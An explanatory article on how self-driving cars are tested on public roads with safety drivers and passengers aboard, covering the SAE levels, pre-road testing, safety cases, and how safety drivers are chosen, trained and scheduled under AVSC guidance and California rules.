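# Testing self-driving cars on public roads with safety drivers and passengers aboard

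## What supervised road testing is and who takes part

Supervised road testing means running an unfinished self-driving system in ordinary traffic with a trained person in the driver's seat, who watches the road and takes over when the system errs. Carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies do it. They also test on private tracks and in simulation, but traffic on public streets is unscripted. Testing there exposes other road users to a system whose faults its makers are still looking for.

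The safety driver, the person at the wheel, goes by several names. Companies use "operator", and Singapore's transport authority uses both "safety operator" and "safety officer". The fullest legal definition is in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's 2026 regulations. Under that definition, a safety driver sits in the driver's seat whether or not the system is on, holds the right class of licence, supervises both the car and the system, and can take over driving at any moment.

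### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016.

| Level | Name | Who does what while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The person drives; the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency |
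| 1 | Driver assistance | The feature steers or controls speed; the person does the rest |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The feature steers and controls speed; the person watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system does all the driving under set conditions; a person must take over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system does all the driving under set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop without help |
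| 5 | Full driving automation | The system does all the driving wherever a person could |

For road testing, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives traffic-jam assist as an example of Level 2. On a crowded freeway, the feature keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must monitor the road the whole time. From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software do all the driving while they are on, and together they are called an automated driving system.

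Newly Possible's online reference *Driving Automation Definitions* applies automation levels to features, though people often apply them to whole cars. When a feature is off or unavailable, the same car needs an ordinary driver. People also often assume that a higher level means better driving, but a level describes what the designers intend the system to do, not how well it does it. A Level 4 prototype in its first week on the road may well drive worse than a good Level 2 feature in a showroom car.

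### One short trip

Suppose an Uber employee orders a test car for a trip from Palo Alto to Mountain View, California. Choosing the destination is not part of what the law calls the "dynamic driving task", because the California DMV's definition excludes trip scheduling and the choice of waypoints. Once the safety driver switches the system on, it performs the whole driving task. It steers, accelerates and brakes, detects and responds to cyclists, and plans and signals lane changes.

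Engineers design a system for particular roads, speeds, weather and hours, which make up its operational design domain. Permits give a fair idea of what a domain looks like. The software company Nuro, whose system drives the car in this example, has a California permit to test without a safety driver in two counties, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, as Electrek reported. The trip to Mountain View on city streets fits inside those limits, but a freeway detour at 65 would not. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), a list from March of that year, the Chinese company WeRide could test without a safety driver only in San Jose and Santa Clara, in daytime and in nothing worse than light rain. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several American cities, had approval for all hours, all speeds and all rain and fog across a much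 larger area. These limits applied to cars with an empty driver's seat. A company with a permit to test with a safety driver could use any public road in the state, including streets where it had no permission to run the system alone.

A test car is halfway to Mountain View when a motorist ahead starts backing into a parking space. The test car stops, waits, and then begins to pull out around the other car into the path of an oncoming van. The safety driver brakes and steers back. This is a takeover, the moment when a human takes over driving from the system. The safety driver need not wait for an alert, and useful takeovers often happen without one. Real test cars can hesitate in a similar way. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Wolmar (2026) describes overtaking a test car that had got stuck in the middle of a one-way street because its system could not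 decide whether a car being parked was in its way.

When the system fails or a trip leaves the operational design domain, either a person must take over the driving or the car must come to a stable stop, which the standards call a minimal risk condition. Engineers call this response the "fallback". A finished Level 4 car must perform the fallback without help, but in a prototype the safety driver is responsible for it because nobody has yet shown that the system can do it.

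A takeover by the safety officer can also end in a crash. On 17 January 2026 a test car of the Singapore transport company ComfortDelGro began changing lanes for no reason that the safety officer aboard could see. The officer took manual control but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the car hit a road divider. According to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA Media Statement on Incident at Edgedale Plains on 17 January 2026* (2026), a later simulation indicated that the car would probably have finished the manoeuvre safely if left alone. The simulation was only a reconstruction, and the officer had to judge from the driver's seat, but the result led the authority and the company to review when a safety officer should intervene and how the change from automated to manual driving should be made.

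### Safety drivers and car owners

A safety driver in a prototype looks to a bystander like the owner of a car with Level 2 driver assistance. Both sit behind a wheel that turns by itself and are supposed to watch the road and step in when needed.

Supervised road testing and Level 2 driver assistance have different purposes. Companies sell Level 2 features to help owners, who remain the drivers for the whole trip. A safety driver works for a company that intends to remove the driver eventually, and part of the job is finding out why it cannot do so yet. In Singapore, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026), safety operators' duties include giving feedback on the car's performance, and they also had to learn to drive from the left-hand seat because cars in Singapore have the wheel on the right. The owner of a car with Level 2 features needs only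 an ordinary licence and is not expected to report to the carmaker.

The presence of a watchful human is therefore a poor way to tell an autonomous test vehicle from a car with driver assistance. If that were the test, every prototype with a safety driver would count as driver assistance, and no company would need a testing permit as long as somebody sat at the wheel. The California DMV states explicitly that a person who monitors the car and stands ready to take over does not change its status as an autonomous test vehicle. The DMV's definition includes cars "designed with the goal" of reaching Levels 3 to 5. If a company's intentions are in doubt, officials may consider the company's own demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage.

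A company's intentions are harder to check than whether someone is in the driver's seat, though, and some companies both sell driver assistance and test autonomous vehicles. Tesla has sold its customers a feature named Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the owner must watch constantly. Product names like this cause much of the confusion between the two. Tesla was also on the DMV's March 2025 list of companies allowed to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver. A year later, it had still not applied for a permit that Nuro had just obtained, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. Automation in a customer's own car is not always driver assistance, either. By March 2025, California had cleared Mercedes-Benz to deploy a Level 3 system, which does all the driving on certain freeways in daytime at up to 40 miles per hour.

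### Who is in the car and who is near it

Besides the safety driver, a test car may carry a second crew member, usually in the front passenger seat, who follows the system's display and logs events so that the driver can keep looking at the road. Engineers also ride along to observe new software. Test passengers, who may be employees, reporters, invited guests or members of the public, have no part in driving or supervising. Under California's rules, a passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but does not switch the system on or monitor it, so an engineer who monitors the system from the back seat is not a passenger. Members of the public may ride in a Californian test vehicle only if the ride is free and the company receives no payment for it. Some programmes replace the safety driver with a safety monitor, an employee who does not sit in the driver's seat and may have only a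 means of stopping the car.

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers outnumber the people aboard and are less involved in the test. Most don't know what stage the system has reached when they meet one of these cars. On 5 November 2026 an autonomous shuttle in Punggol, a district of Singapore, failed to give way to a woman and child at a crossing. Its operator, the ride-hailing company Grab, was reviewing the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Grab reviewing incident after autonomous shuttle fails to give way* (2026). Less serious problems are probably more common. Witnesses told the London Assembly's transport committee about hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and awkward encounters with emergency services, according to *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

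### From the first tests to a public service

Companies are usually described as going from prototype to service in four steps, though in practice the order is looser, as the three programmes below show. The steps are drivered testing, with a safety driver at the wheel; driverless testing, with that seat empty; rides for employees; and rides for the public. Each step normally needs new permission, and California also sets a minimum test mileage.

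The first is the robotaxi that Lucid builds, Nuro's software drives and Uber will offer through its app. Testing began without automation. In October 2025 people were driving the cars by hand on public roads, a Nuro spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis*, 2025). Nuro-led autonomous testing with safety drivers followed in December in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lucid (2026). Riders joined in April 2026, before any car had run empty. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* describes selected Uber employees ordering trips through the app with a safety driver behind the wheel.

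That same month Nuro received its permit for driverless testing, and later a separate approval to carry passengers with a safety driver aboard. Neither allowed paid rides for the public, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. The companies announced only on 24 November that they had begun tests with nobody in the driver's seat. By then more than 100 of the cars had been on the roads of San Francisco and Houston, all with a human supervisor, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Safety drivers stayed in the Houston cars. In the Bay Area, employees will be the first to ride without a safety driver. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 as the target for the public, though in January the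 partners had hoped to carry customers before the end of 2026.

Employees ride at two stages of this programme, one with a safety driver and one without. A company can change who may ride without changing whether anyone sits at the wheel, and vice versa.

In Singapore, two operators run shuttles in Punggol under the Land Transport Authority. Grab runs two routes with vehicles from WeRide, and ComfortDelGro runs one with vehicles from Pony.ai, both Chinese developers. Grab (2025) reports that it began testing there in mid-October 2025, when its first safety operator trainees were also moving on to road training. Wong (2026) reports in *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol* that ComfortDelGro took invited riders from April 2026 and opened free rides to everyone on 22 June. By 12 July, more than 11,500 people had ridden the two operators' shuttles. The Land Transport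 Authority reported in *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026) that 99% of some 900 riders surveyed felt safe and would recommend the trip. These riders had chosen to get in, with a safety operator aboard, and the figure doesn't measure how the shuttles seemed to people crossing the road.

The Land Transport Authority's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* sets out a plan that ends in a full commercial service, with safety operators on board at all times even after fares begin. Grab has meanwhile been expanding its programme. In July it announced an on-demand service, open first to trial riders and then to the paying public from the fourth quarter, and in September it set out to increase its fleet from 10 vehicles to 50, according to CNA's *Grab to expand autonomous vehicle fleet from 10 to 50* (2026). Free trial rides were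 still running in early November.

Testing in London is at an earlier stage, and companies there have approached it differently. Waymo began testing in the city in 2026 with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, and had a fleet of 100 vehicles by June, according to the London Assembly (2026). Wolmar wrote in October of only a couple of dozen test vehicles in the whole city. The Assembly's figure is for a fleet and Wolmar's is for cars out on test runs, which may explain some of the gap. Uber and the British developer Wayve took passengers sooner, launching rides in early September in Ford Mustang Mach-Es. *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026) counts these rides as autonomous, although drivers were still on board. A month later, the London Assembly's committee wrote that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched anywhere in Europe. Both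 statements can be true because a passenger service with safety drivers is not driverless.

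## What is tested before the car enters traffic

Before a prototype drives itself on a public street, its developer usually tests the parts on a bench, the software in simulation and the whole car on a private track. Employees also drive the intended streets by hand, sometimes with the software running but disconnected from the controls. A safety driver switches the system on in traffic only after these steps. The steps overlap, because every drive produces recordings for the simulator and developers repeat some of the earlier tests after every software change. Companies use much the same tests later to decide whether to remove the safety driver, and most of the detail they publish is about that decision.

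### Components and faults

Component testing starts with a list of things that could go wrong, such as a camera freezing or the steering motor receiving a wrong command. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily a person could keep control. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electrical and electronic systems, converts these ratings into integrity levels from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

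Engineers then cause the failures on purpose. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the real computer to a simulated car and cut a sensor feed or corrupt a message. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, injects faults this way and also tests the vehicle on a closed course, according to *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company's own account, reprinted by CleanTechnica. The car passes if its monitors detect the fault and it keeps operating on a backup or reaches a safe state.

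Research prototypes often can't meet production standards. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes four driverless vehicles that a German research project, UNICARagil, built from scratch. Their parts were less reliable than series-production parts, so the team compensated with people and procedures, including track marshals who could stop a vehicle by radio. The engineers treated the project's experimental "safe halt" function as another possible cause of a malfunction rather than as protection.

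On a public road the safety driver does the marshals' job, and can do it only if the brake pedal and steering wheel still respond when the added computer fails. In J3018, the main American guidance on supervised road testing, SAE International (2020) therefore asks developers to analyse and test every interface between the production car and the parts they have added.

A self-driving car can do the wrong thing even when every part works, and bench tests can't find these cases. For example, a camera may capture a clear image of a plastic bag, which the software then mistakes for a rock. The standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards, and developers look for many of them in simulation.

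### Simulation and replay

Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, uses two kinds of simulation, according to its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). In synthetic simulation, engineers build a virtual scene and vary it. In replay, they run new software on a recording of a real drive to see how the software would have responded. Motional puts every major release through the equivalent of 15 years of simulated driving.

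The choice of scenes matters more than the total time driven, because fifteen years of uneventful driving would prove little. Zoox's simulator searches for the conditions in which a collision is most likely and generates variations of them. Because these scenes are far more dangerous than ordinary driving, Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets such conditions.

Each company sets its own pass mark. Zoox adds up the estimated risk from its driving software, vehicles and operations, and expresses the total as miles per collision, per injury and per death. The result must be "significantly safer" than a benchmark that Zoox builds from American crash data and adjusts for the speeds of the roads it uses. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that the company has not defined "significantly" or published the figure its fleet now reaches. Because rare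 emergencies barely affect an average, Zoox tests them separately, in scenarios where the car must do at least as well as an ordinary human driver. Waymo describes a similar test in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). It runs a candidate release through scenarios chosen for one operational design domain, scores each scenario for collisions and serious injuries, and compares the total with acceptance criteria.

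Replay is limited because recorded road users can't react to the test car. If the new software pulls out two seconds earlier than the human driver did, the van behind still follows its recorded path, even if that path runs through the test car. The carmaker GM uses a closed-loop simulator, developed at Cruise, its former robotaxi business, in which the car and the other road users respond to one another. The results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

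Engineers can also only simulate what they have recorded or thought of. In July 2026 Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis after one drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas, The Next Web reported. Software that Zoox had been installing since 23 April could fail to detect heavy smoke, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator.

### Closed-course tests

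On a closed course, the real car drives through staged traffic. Crews can pull a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van, repeat the scene at several speeds, and switch off a sensor while the car is moving. Zoox uses its track for scenes that test the sensors, because such scenes are hard to simulate accurately and rarely appear in recorded drives. Motional also trains its safety drivers on a closed course.

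Track tests check the simulator as well as the car. Before Waymo starts driverless operation in a new domain, its engineers run the same software on the track and in simulation and compare the results, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. A large mismatch would cast doubt on thousands of tests passed in simulation. A developer may also use the track to find a prototype's limits. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (2024) describes such tests on a Level 3 car before a project in rural Ohio put it on public roads.

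A weakness of track testing is its small number of trials. If a car passes a staged crossing 30 times out of 30, the result rules out only failure rates above about one in ten, with 95% confidence. The staged pedestrian also follows a script, and some collisions are too dangerous to stage with real vehicles.

### Manual driving and shadow mode

Many developers have people drive the streets manually before the software does. The car's sensors record the road, and engineers build a map from the recordings. Motional's map holds lane geometry, traffic controls and pedestrian infrastructure, and the car uses it to work out its position. GM's data-collection cars covered more than a million miles in 34 states before GM began supervised testing. A mapping drive succeeds if the map matches the street and the car can use it to locate itself. Mapping provides no evidence of how the software would drive,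 and the map goes out of date when a road crew moves a lane.

The next step is shadow mode, in which the software runs while a person drives. The system receives live sensor data and plans its own route through traffic, but none of its commands reach the steering or brakes. Engineers look at the moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. Motional uses shadow mode to see how new features respond to real traffic before wider release. J3018 accepts it as an alternative to verifying that the added software can diagnose its own safety-critical failures.

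Shadow mode adds little risk beyond that of ordinary driving, but it can't show how a manoeuvre the software would have made would have ended. If the software would have overtaken a bus but the human driver waited behind it, nobody learns what the bus would have done during the overtaking.

### The first supervised drives

After a release passes these tests, a safety driver takes it into traffic, usually under easy conditions. Graduated testing means widening those conditions in steps, for example from quiet streets in daylight to busier ones at night. The first edition of SAE International's J3018 (2015) included guidance on graduated testing. GM reached this point in March 2026, according to its *Building the case for AV safety* (2026).

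These drives are mainly meant to find situations nobody thought to test. Motional says it wants to learn whether the rate of unknown hazardous situations is low enough, and its cars have encountered sandstorms in Las Vegas and snow in Pittsburgh. Zoox uses supervised driving as a last check before it clears each new release for driverless use. Its robotaxis have no steering wheel, so safety drivers test the release in conventional cars fitted with the company's system.

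When a safety driver takes over, engineers can't see whether the car would have stopped in time, which is what they most want to know. They have to simulate what the car would have done, as the Singapore authorities did after the January crash at Edgedale Plains.

Road miles are also weak evidence about rare events. If a fleet drives N miles without a given kind of event, we can say with 95% confidence that the event's rate is below about 3 in N miles. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox vice president Qi Hommes said that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to count, but not for deaths. Driving 3 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below about one per million miles, while American drivers average something like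 80 to 90 million miles per death.

### What a software update sets off

A regression test repeats an old test to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Driving software needs many of them because its parts are closely connected. Retraining a neural network on more examples of cyclists also changes how it recognizes everything else, and a release that is better on average can be worse at one junction.

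Motional's developers test new builds daily, promote the promising ones to release candidates and choose the best for full validation. Waymo applies twelve readiness criteria before safety-relevant updates and before moving to a new area or vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Repeating every test after every change would take too long, so someone has to decide which tests a change could affect. Loba and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with deciding when a change should cancel an existing approval. Under J3018, a qualified engineer must judge that a change poses no unacceptable risk before anyone makes it during a drive, and managers should tell the test crew about updates that affect how the car drives.

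Suppose a company's cars have so far avoided unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and a new software release allows the cars to make them. The numbers that follow are invented.

The car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lanes, and the engineers want two more in reserve. At 40 miles per hour an oncoming car covers about 350 feet in six seconds, so the software must judge its speed correctly from at least that far away. At 50 miles per hour the oncoming car covers the same distance in 4.8 seconds, which leaves only 0.8 seconds in reserve. The simulated tests therefore vary the oncoming car's speed as well as its distance, and some hide a motorcycle behind an oncoming truck that is waiting to turn.

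The car passes the tests of the new turns but fails an old test. The software uses the same code to judge gaps for right turns at red lights, and the car now waits so long there that simulated drivers behind it start to pull around. The engineers fix this and run both sets of tests again.

The engineers then estimate the total risk. The previous release had an estimated one collision per 800,000 miles. The simulator predicts one collision per 400,000 left turns, and the cars would make such a turn every four miles, so the new feature adds one collision per 1.6 million miles. Adding the two rates, 1.25 and 0.625 collisions per million miles, gives 1.875, or one collision every 533,000 miles. If the company's target is one collision per 600,000 miles, the release fails. A revised version that halves the risk of the turn brings the total to one collision every 640,000 miles, and the release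 goes to the track.

On the test track, a remote-controlled foam car plays the oncoming vehicle, and engineers cut the radar halfway through a left turn. To pass the test, the car must clear the junction before stopping. Stopping at once is sensible for many faults, but here it would leave the car sideways in the oncoming lane. The safety drivers also learn how late they can brake and still stop in time. Next, the drivers make left turns by hand while the software runs in shadow mode, logging when it would have started each turn. Engineers examine every case in which the software would have gone and the driver waited. The crew then tries the turns with the software in control at a few quiet junctions, in daylight and without passengers.

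### What J3018 and California law require

J3018 is voluntary and does not specify how much of this testing is enough. The 2015 edition assumed that a prototype had already passed laboratory or closed-course tests, and the 2020 edition does not cover closed-course, simulation or component testing. Its advice begins when a safety driver takes the car onto the road.

Section 227.18(b) of the California DMV regulations prohibits a company from testing on public roads until it has tested its vehicles under "controlled conditions that simulate, as closely as practicable, each Operational Design Domain" it intends to use. The company must also have "reasonably determined" that operating there is safe. The same wording was in the California Code of Regulations before the 2026 rules.

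The section covers every public-road test, with or without a safety driver, but it sets no mileage, list of scenarios or pass mark. The company makes the determination itself. Software simulation alone would probably not satisfy the rule, because the rule refers to testing the vehicles, although it does not mention a test track.

Section 227.18(b) does not mention software updates either. Whether it covers the left-turn release depends on how the company defined its operational design domain, which under the DMV's definition can include the presence or absence of certain road features. If the domain excluded junctions with unprotected left turns, the release extends it, and the company must test under controlled conditions first. If the domain already included them and the cars took other routes, only the company's own procedures call for new tests.

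### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case explains why a car is fit for the road, which test results alone do not. It starts from a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For supervised testing, the main claim might be that the test fleet poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on the road. The smaller claims would be that the safety driver is paying attention, can handle the system's errors and has enough time to do so. The left-turn release would make the claim about time harder to support, because a car that sets off into a gap that is too small may leave the driver less than a second to respond.

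GM keeps one safety case for its supervised test fleet and another for the product it hopes to sell. The self-driving truck developer Aurora (2022) made about 200 claims in its safety case for driving with an operator behind the wheel and almost 500 in its case for driving without one. It used simpler checklists for manual driving and closed-track work because the risks were different. A board of senior leaders decided whether each case was good enough. Aurora still organizes its public reporting around this structure (*Driverless Safety Report 2025*, 2025).

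UL 4600, a standard published in 2020, gives guidance on building a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), safety cases have since become best practice in the industry. UL 4600 is used to evaluate the argument and evidence, so a car does not pass it the way it passes a crash test. An article in SAE Update (2023) featuring Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, assigned J3018 to road testing, and UL 4600 and the two ISO standards to operation without a driver. It also suggested that companies publicly pledge to follow the standards. Motional makes a looser commitment, that it "considers and utilizes relevant elements" of UL 4600.

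California now requires companies to submit a description of their safety case even for a permit to test with a safety driver. The document is still the company's own argument, a point Axios made about Zoox's framework, which no independent body had certified. Waymo acknowledged in 2025 that the industry had no consensus on how to establish readiness. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company combines test results with engineering judgement, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the readiness decision as an assessment of the remaining risk. UNICARagil hired an outside certification agency to watch tests and check the safety work, but Loba and colleagues warn that the agency's recommendation should not be the only reason to approve a vehicle.

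| Step | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| Tests under controlled conditions for each operational design domain | California law |
| Safety case | California law; UL 4600 gives guidance on building it |
| Component and fault tests | ISO 26262; J3018 for links between the production car and added parts |
| Review before adjusting software during a drive | J3018 |
| Telling test crews about updates | J3018 |
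| Simulation and replay | Company custom, though the results often support the safety case |
| Mapping drives | Company custom |
| Shadow mode | Company custom; J3018 accepts it in place of verified self-diagnostics |
| Choice of regression tests | Company custom |
| Rehearsal before guests ride | Company custom |

### Before each group boards

Section 227.18(b) applies the same way no matter who is in the car, so the conditions for carrying passengers come mostly from custom and common sense. Before the crew drives on public roads without passengers, the company should finish the controlled tests, check that the takeover controls work when the added hardware fails, and tell the crew what has changed.

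Employees are often the first passengers, as they were in the Uber and Nuro programme, but those who don't work on the cars are no better prepared for a sudden swerve than any other rider. Before employees board, the crew should have driven the same release on the same roads, and engineers should have dealt with the serious errors that led to takeovers. The company also has to test things that matter only with passengers aboard, such as where the car drops people off and what it does if someone opens a door while it is moving.

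UNICARagil is a careful model for demonstrations to reporters and guests, although its vehicles ran only on a test track. The project began with manual driving at about 5 kilometres per hour, then moved to manual driving at higher speeds and to automated driving with safety drivers. It then rehearsed the full demonstration without guests and admitted them only in the fifth and last stage. A committee approved each stage, and the documents for the last one ran to about 700 pages per vehicle. A company showing a car on public roads could rehearse in the same way by driving the planned route with the exact software release the guests will ride with, and by leaving out any feature added that week. California's definition of testing includes "demonstrating" a system, so a press ride on a public road there also needs a testing permit.

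Members of the public usually choose their own destinations, so the evidence has to cover the whole service area rather than one rehearsed route. Motional already offers rides on the Las Vegas Strip through a ride-hail company, with an operator aboard.

Testing with no one in the driver's seat would require a different safety case. In California, that case must also cover remote assistance, interactions with police and fire crews, and misuse by passengers, none of which the state requires in a safety case for testing with a safety driver.

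## How safety drivers are chosen, trained and scheduled

Companies rely on safety drivers to catch whatever their own tests missed. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE International, gives detailed guidance on preparing these drivers in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which applies to Level 4 and 5 prototypes. Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving unit contributed to the document, while Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are not among the contributors it lists. No law requires anyone to follow it, but all the consortium's members were to support it in their own operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019).

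### From application to solo driving

A robotaxi company that follows the guidance requires applicants to have the right class of licence and at least three years' driving experience. It gives them a basic driving test and checks their driving records, rejecting anyone with a serious violation, such as street racing or drink-driving, in the previous three years. An outside firm tests them for opiates, cocaine, marijuana, PCP and amphetamines. The company also runs a criminal background check going back at least three years and rejects anyone with a felony in that period.

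The guidance's three-year minimum for background checks is short. The Information reported that for five months in 2018 Waymo employed a backup driver who had been in federal prison about five years earlier and had once pleaded guilty to trying to disrupt California's power grid. A three-year check might not have found the conviction. Waymo later fired the driver and told some employees that the driver posed a safety risk, according to a person briefed on the matter.

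Ruth's interviewers also consider her attitude. The consortium recommends people who like new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and who expect the system to fail. That expectation is hard to maintain because a driver sees fewer failures as the system improves.

Safety drivers start their training in a classroom and on a closed course, without any automation. They learn traffic law, stopping distances, how to swerve and regain control, and how to notice when their attention is slipping. Then they drive by hand with an instructor in and around the area where the company will test. They must pass a written exam and a driving test before they move on to the automated system.

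In the classroom, instructors explain what each sensor does well and badly, so that Ruth can adjust her trust in the system to the conditions. If she knows that low sun can blind a camera, she will watch more closely when driving toward the sun. She also learns to tell at a glance whether the system is on, because if she wrongly believes it is, nobody is driving the car.

On the closed course, actors play pedestrians and other road users in scenes whose outcome the instructors already know, which teaches Ruth how the car normally behaves. The instructors then train her with fault injection, a method developers use to test the car. They stage situations the system cannot handle, so that she has to take over, and run the system in a degraded state so that she learns to recognize the signs. She can practise the most dangerous scenes in a simulator.

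The consortium rules out fault injection on public roads, where an instructor would rely on a trainee to protect strangers from a fault the instructor had caused. Trainees therefore encounter only accidental faults in traffic and get little practice there in some skills, so the consortium recommends that qualified drivers return to the closed course periodically.

After another written test and a closed-course assessment, Ruth goes out on public roads. She may begin as an observer or second crew member before moving to the driver's seat, where experienced staff check her work in increasingly difficult traffic. The guidance sets no minimum hours or miles for any stage, so the company decides when she is ready to drive without a trainer.

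The company keeps checking a safety driver after she qualifies. It monitors her driving record, may test her for drugs at random, and re-examines her on the current hardware and software. If she breaks a rule or spends a long time away from testing, she may have to repeat some or all of the training.

### A shift

Before a shift, a support team confirms that new software has passed its regression tests, collects notes from earlier trips, and checks that the crew are rested. At least once a day, a manager briefs the crew on what has changed since their last test, the system's known limits, the route, the weather and whom to call after an incident. If the cars have just received the left-turn release described earlier, Ruth should hear about it at this briefing, before the car turns across oncoming traffic. She then walks round the car to check the tyres, windscreen and lights, and to make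 sure the sensors are clean and firmly attached.

Any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip should restart this process. On 5 November, a shuttle testing a new route for Grab's on-demand service had a near miss in Punggol, according to CNA's *LTA directs Grab to pause some AV testing after near miss* (2026). AsiaOne reported that the shuttle had its indicator on and that the crossing was clear when it began to turn left. A schoolgirl then stepped out alone, about five seconds after the pedestrian light had turned green. The Land Transport Authority joined Grab's review of the incident and told the company to pause some testing. A safety operator who knows that children use a crossing in the morning can be ready to brake before the turn begins.

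Once the car is moving, the safety driver may not use a phone or other personal devices, eat, smoke or wear headphones. Conversation should be only about operating the car safely, which would be difficult if a reporter in the back seat were asking questions. The guidance gives no advice about passengers.

The baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, so eight hours of driving would include three breaks. Breaks this short count as working time under American labour law. The company can adjust the length and frequency of breaks to suit the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how much rest the driver has had. Drivers should also feel free to stop whenever they need to.

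The consortium found no definitive research on how long shifts should be, so it recommends that companies set their own maximum, taking account of federal rules for other jobs. Those rules limit airline pilots to eight or nine hours of flying, bus drivers to 10 hours of driving and truck drivers to 11, while train crews may work up to 12. The limits vary enough that a company could use one of them to justify almost any ordinary working day.

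The guidance also recommends monitoring and recording the driver. Depending on the system under test, a device in the cabin tracks the driver's eyes, head and hands and sounds a warning when attention drifts. If the device gives no live warnings, staff should review the data from time to time. These reviews may identify a driver who often looks away, but they come too late to wake one who has fallen asleep. Gitlin (2025), in *Tesla safety driver falls asleep during passenger's robotaxi ride*, reported that a Tesla passenger in San Francisco posted a video in November 2025 of the operator asleep in the driver's seat.

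After the shift, the crew tell the engineers how the system performed and record every unplanned takeover and its outcome. A separate team reviews unfamiliar situations, and the next crew's briefing covers any newly discovered limits of the system.

### Why two people ride in early tests

The consortium recommends having at least two people in the car during early testing, which it defines as the stage when a company first demonstrates a prototype in the setting where it is meant to work. The 2019 edition of SAE International's J3018 also recommended two people, partly so that they could keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*.

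While the driver watches the road, the second person follows the system's display, takes notes and talks to the control centre. If the display doesn't show a cyclist ahead, for example, the second person tells the driver, who can brake without having looked away from the road. Either of them may raise any concern, but the division of work must be clear so that they don't both look at the display and leave nobody watching the road.

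This advice is weak because it covers only early testing. The guidance warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as failures become rarer, yet it stops recommending a second person once the system matures, when a single driver may go for hours without needing to intervene. The consortium suggests that cabin monitoring may become more important at that stage. Saving a second salary in every car is an obvious reason for companies to prefer a single driver, and Uber had cut its crews to one person before the fatal crash in Tempe in 2018.

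### Revisions since 2019

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has apparently not revised the best practice. SAE's catalogue dates it to 8 November 2019 and lists no later edition. The consortium has updated other guidance, including *AVSC Best Practice for First Responder Interactions* (2024), which first came out in 2020.

However, SAE International substantially revised J3018 in December 2020 to include much of the 2019 advice, and raised it from an information report to a recommended practice. J3018 also covers Level 3 prototypes, which the consortium's document does not. The 2020 edition is still current, so both documents predate the robotaxi programmes in Houston and Punggol.

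### California's binding rules

In California, sections 227.32 to 227.36 of the DMV's testing regulations set the minimum requirements for safety drivers. The DMV issues a permit to each driver by name, and the company must keep a copy in the car. The company must certify that the driver has held a licence for three years, has no more than one violation point, and was not at fault in a crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs rules out an applicant for ten years, compared with three in the consortium's guidance. The company must enrol its drivers in a programme through which the DMV reports changes in their records, and immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies.

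Section 227.36 of California's rules requires a training programme that includes driving time with an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The training must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the system. The company sends the DMV a course outline and reports any material change within ten business days. The consortium suggested in 2019 that states could compare these outlines with its own document, but California's rules do not set a standard for the comparison.

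| | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (voluntary) | California DMV, sections 227.32–227.36 (binding) |
|---|---|---|
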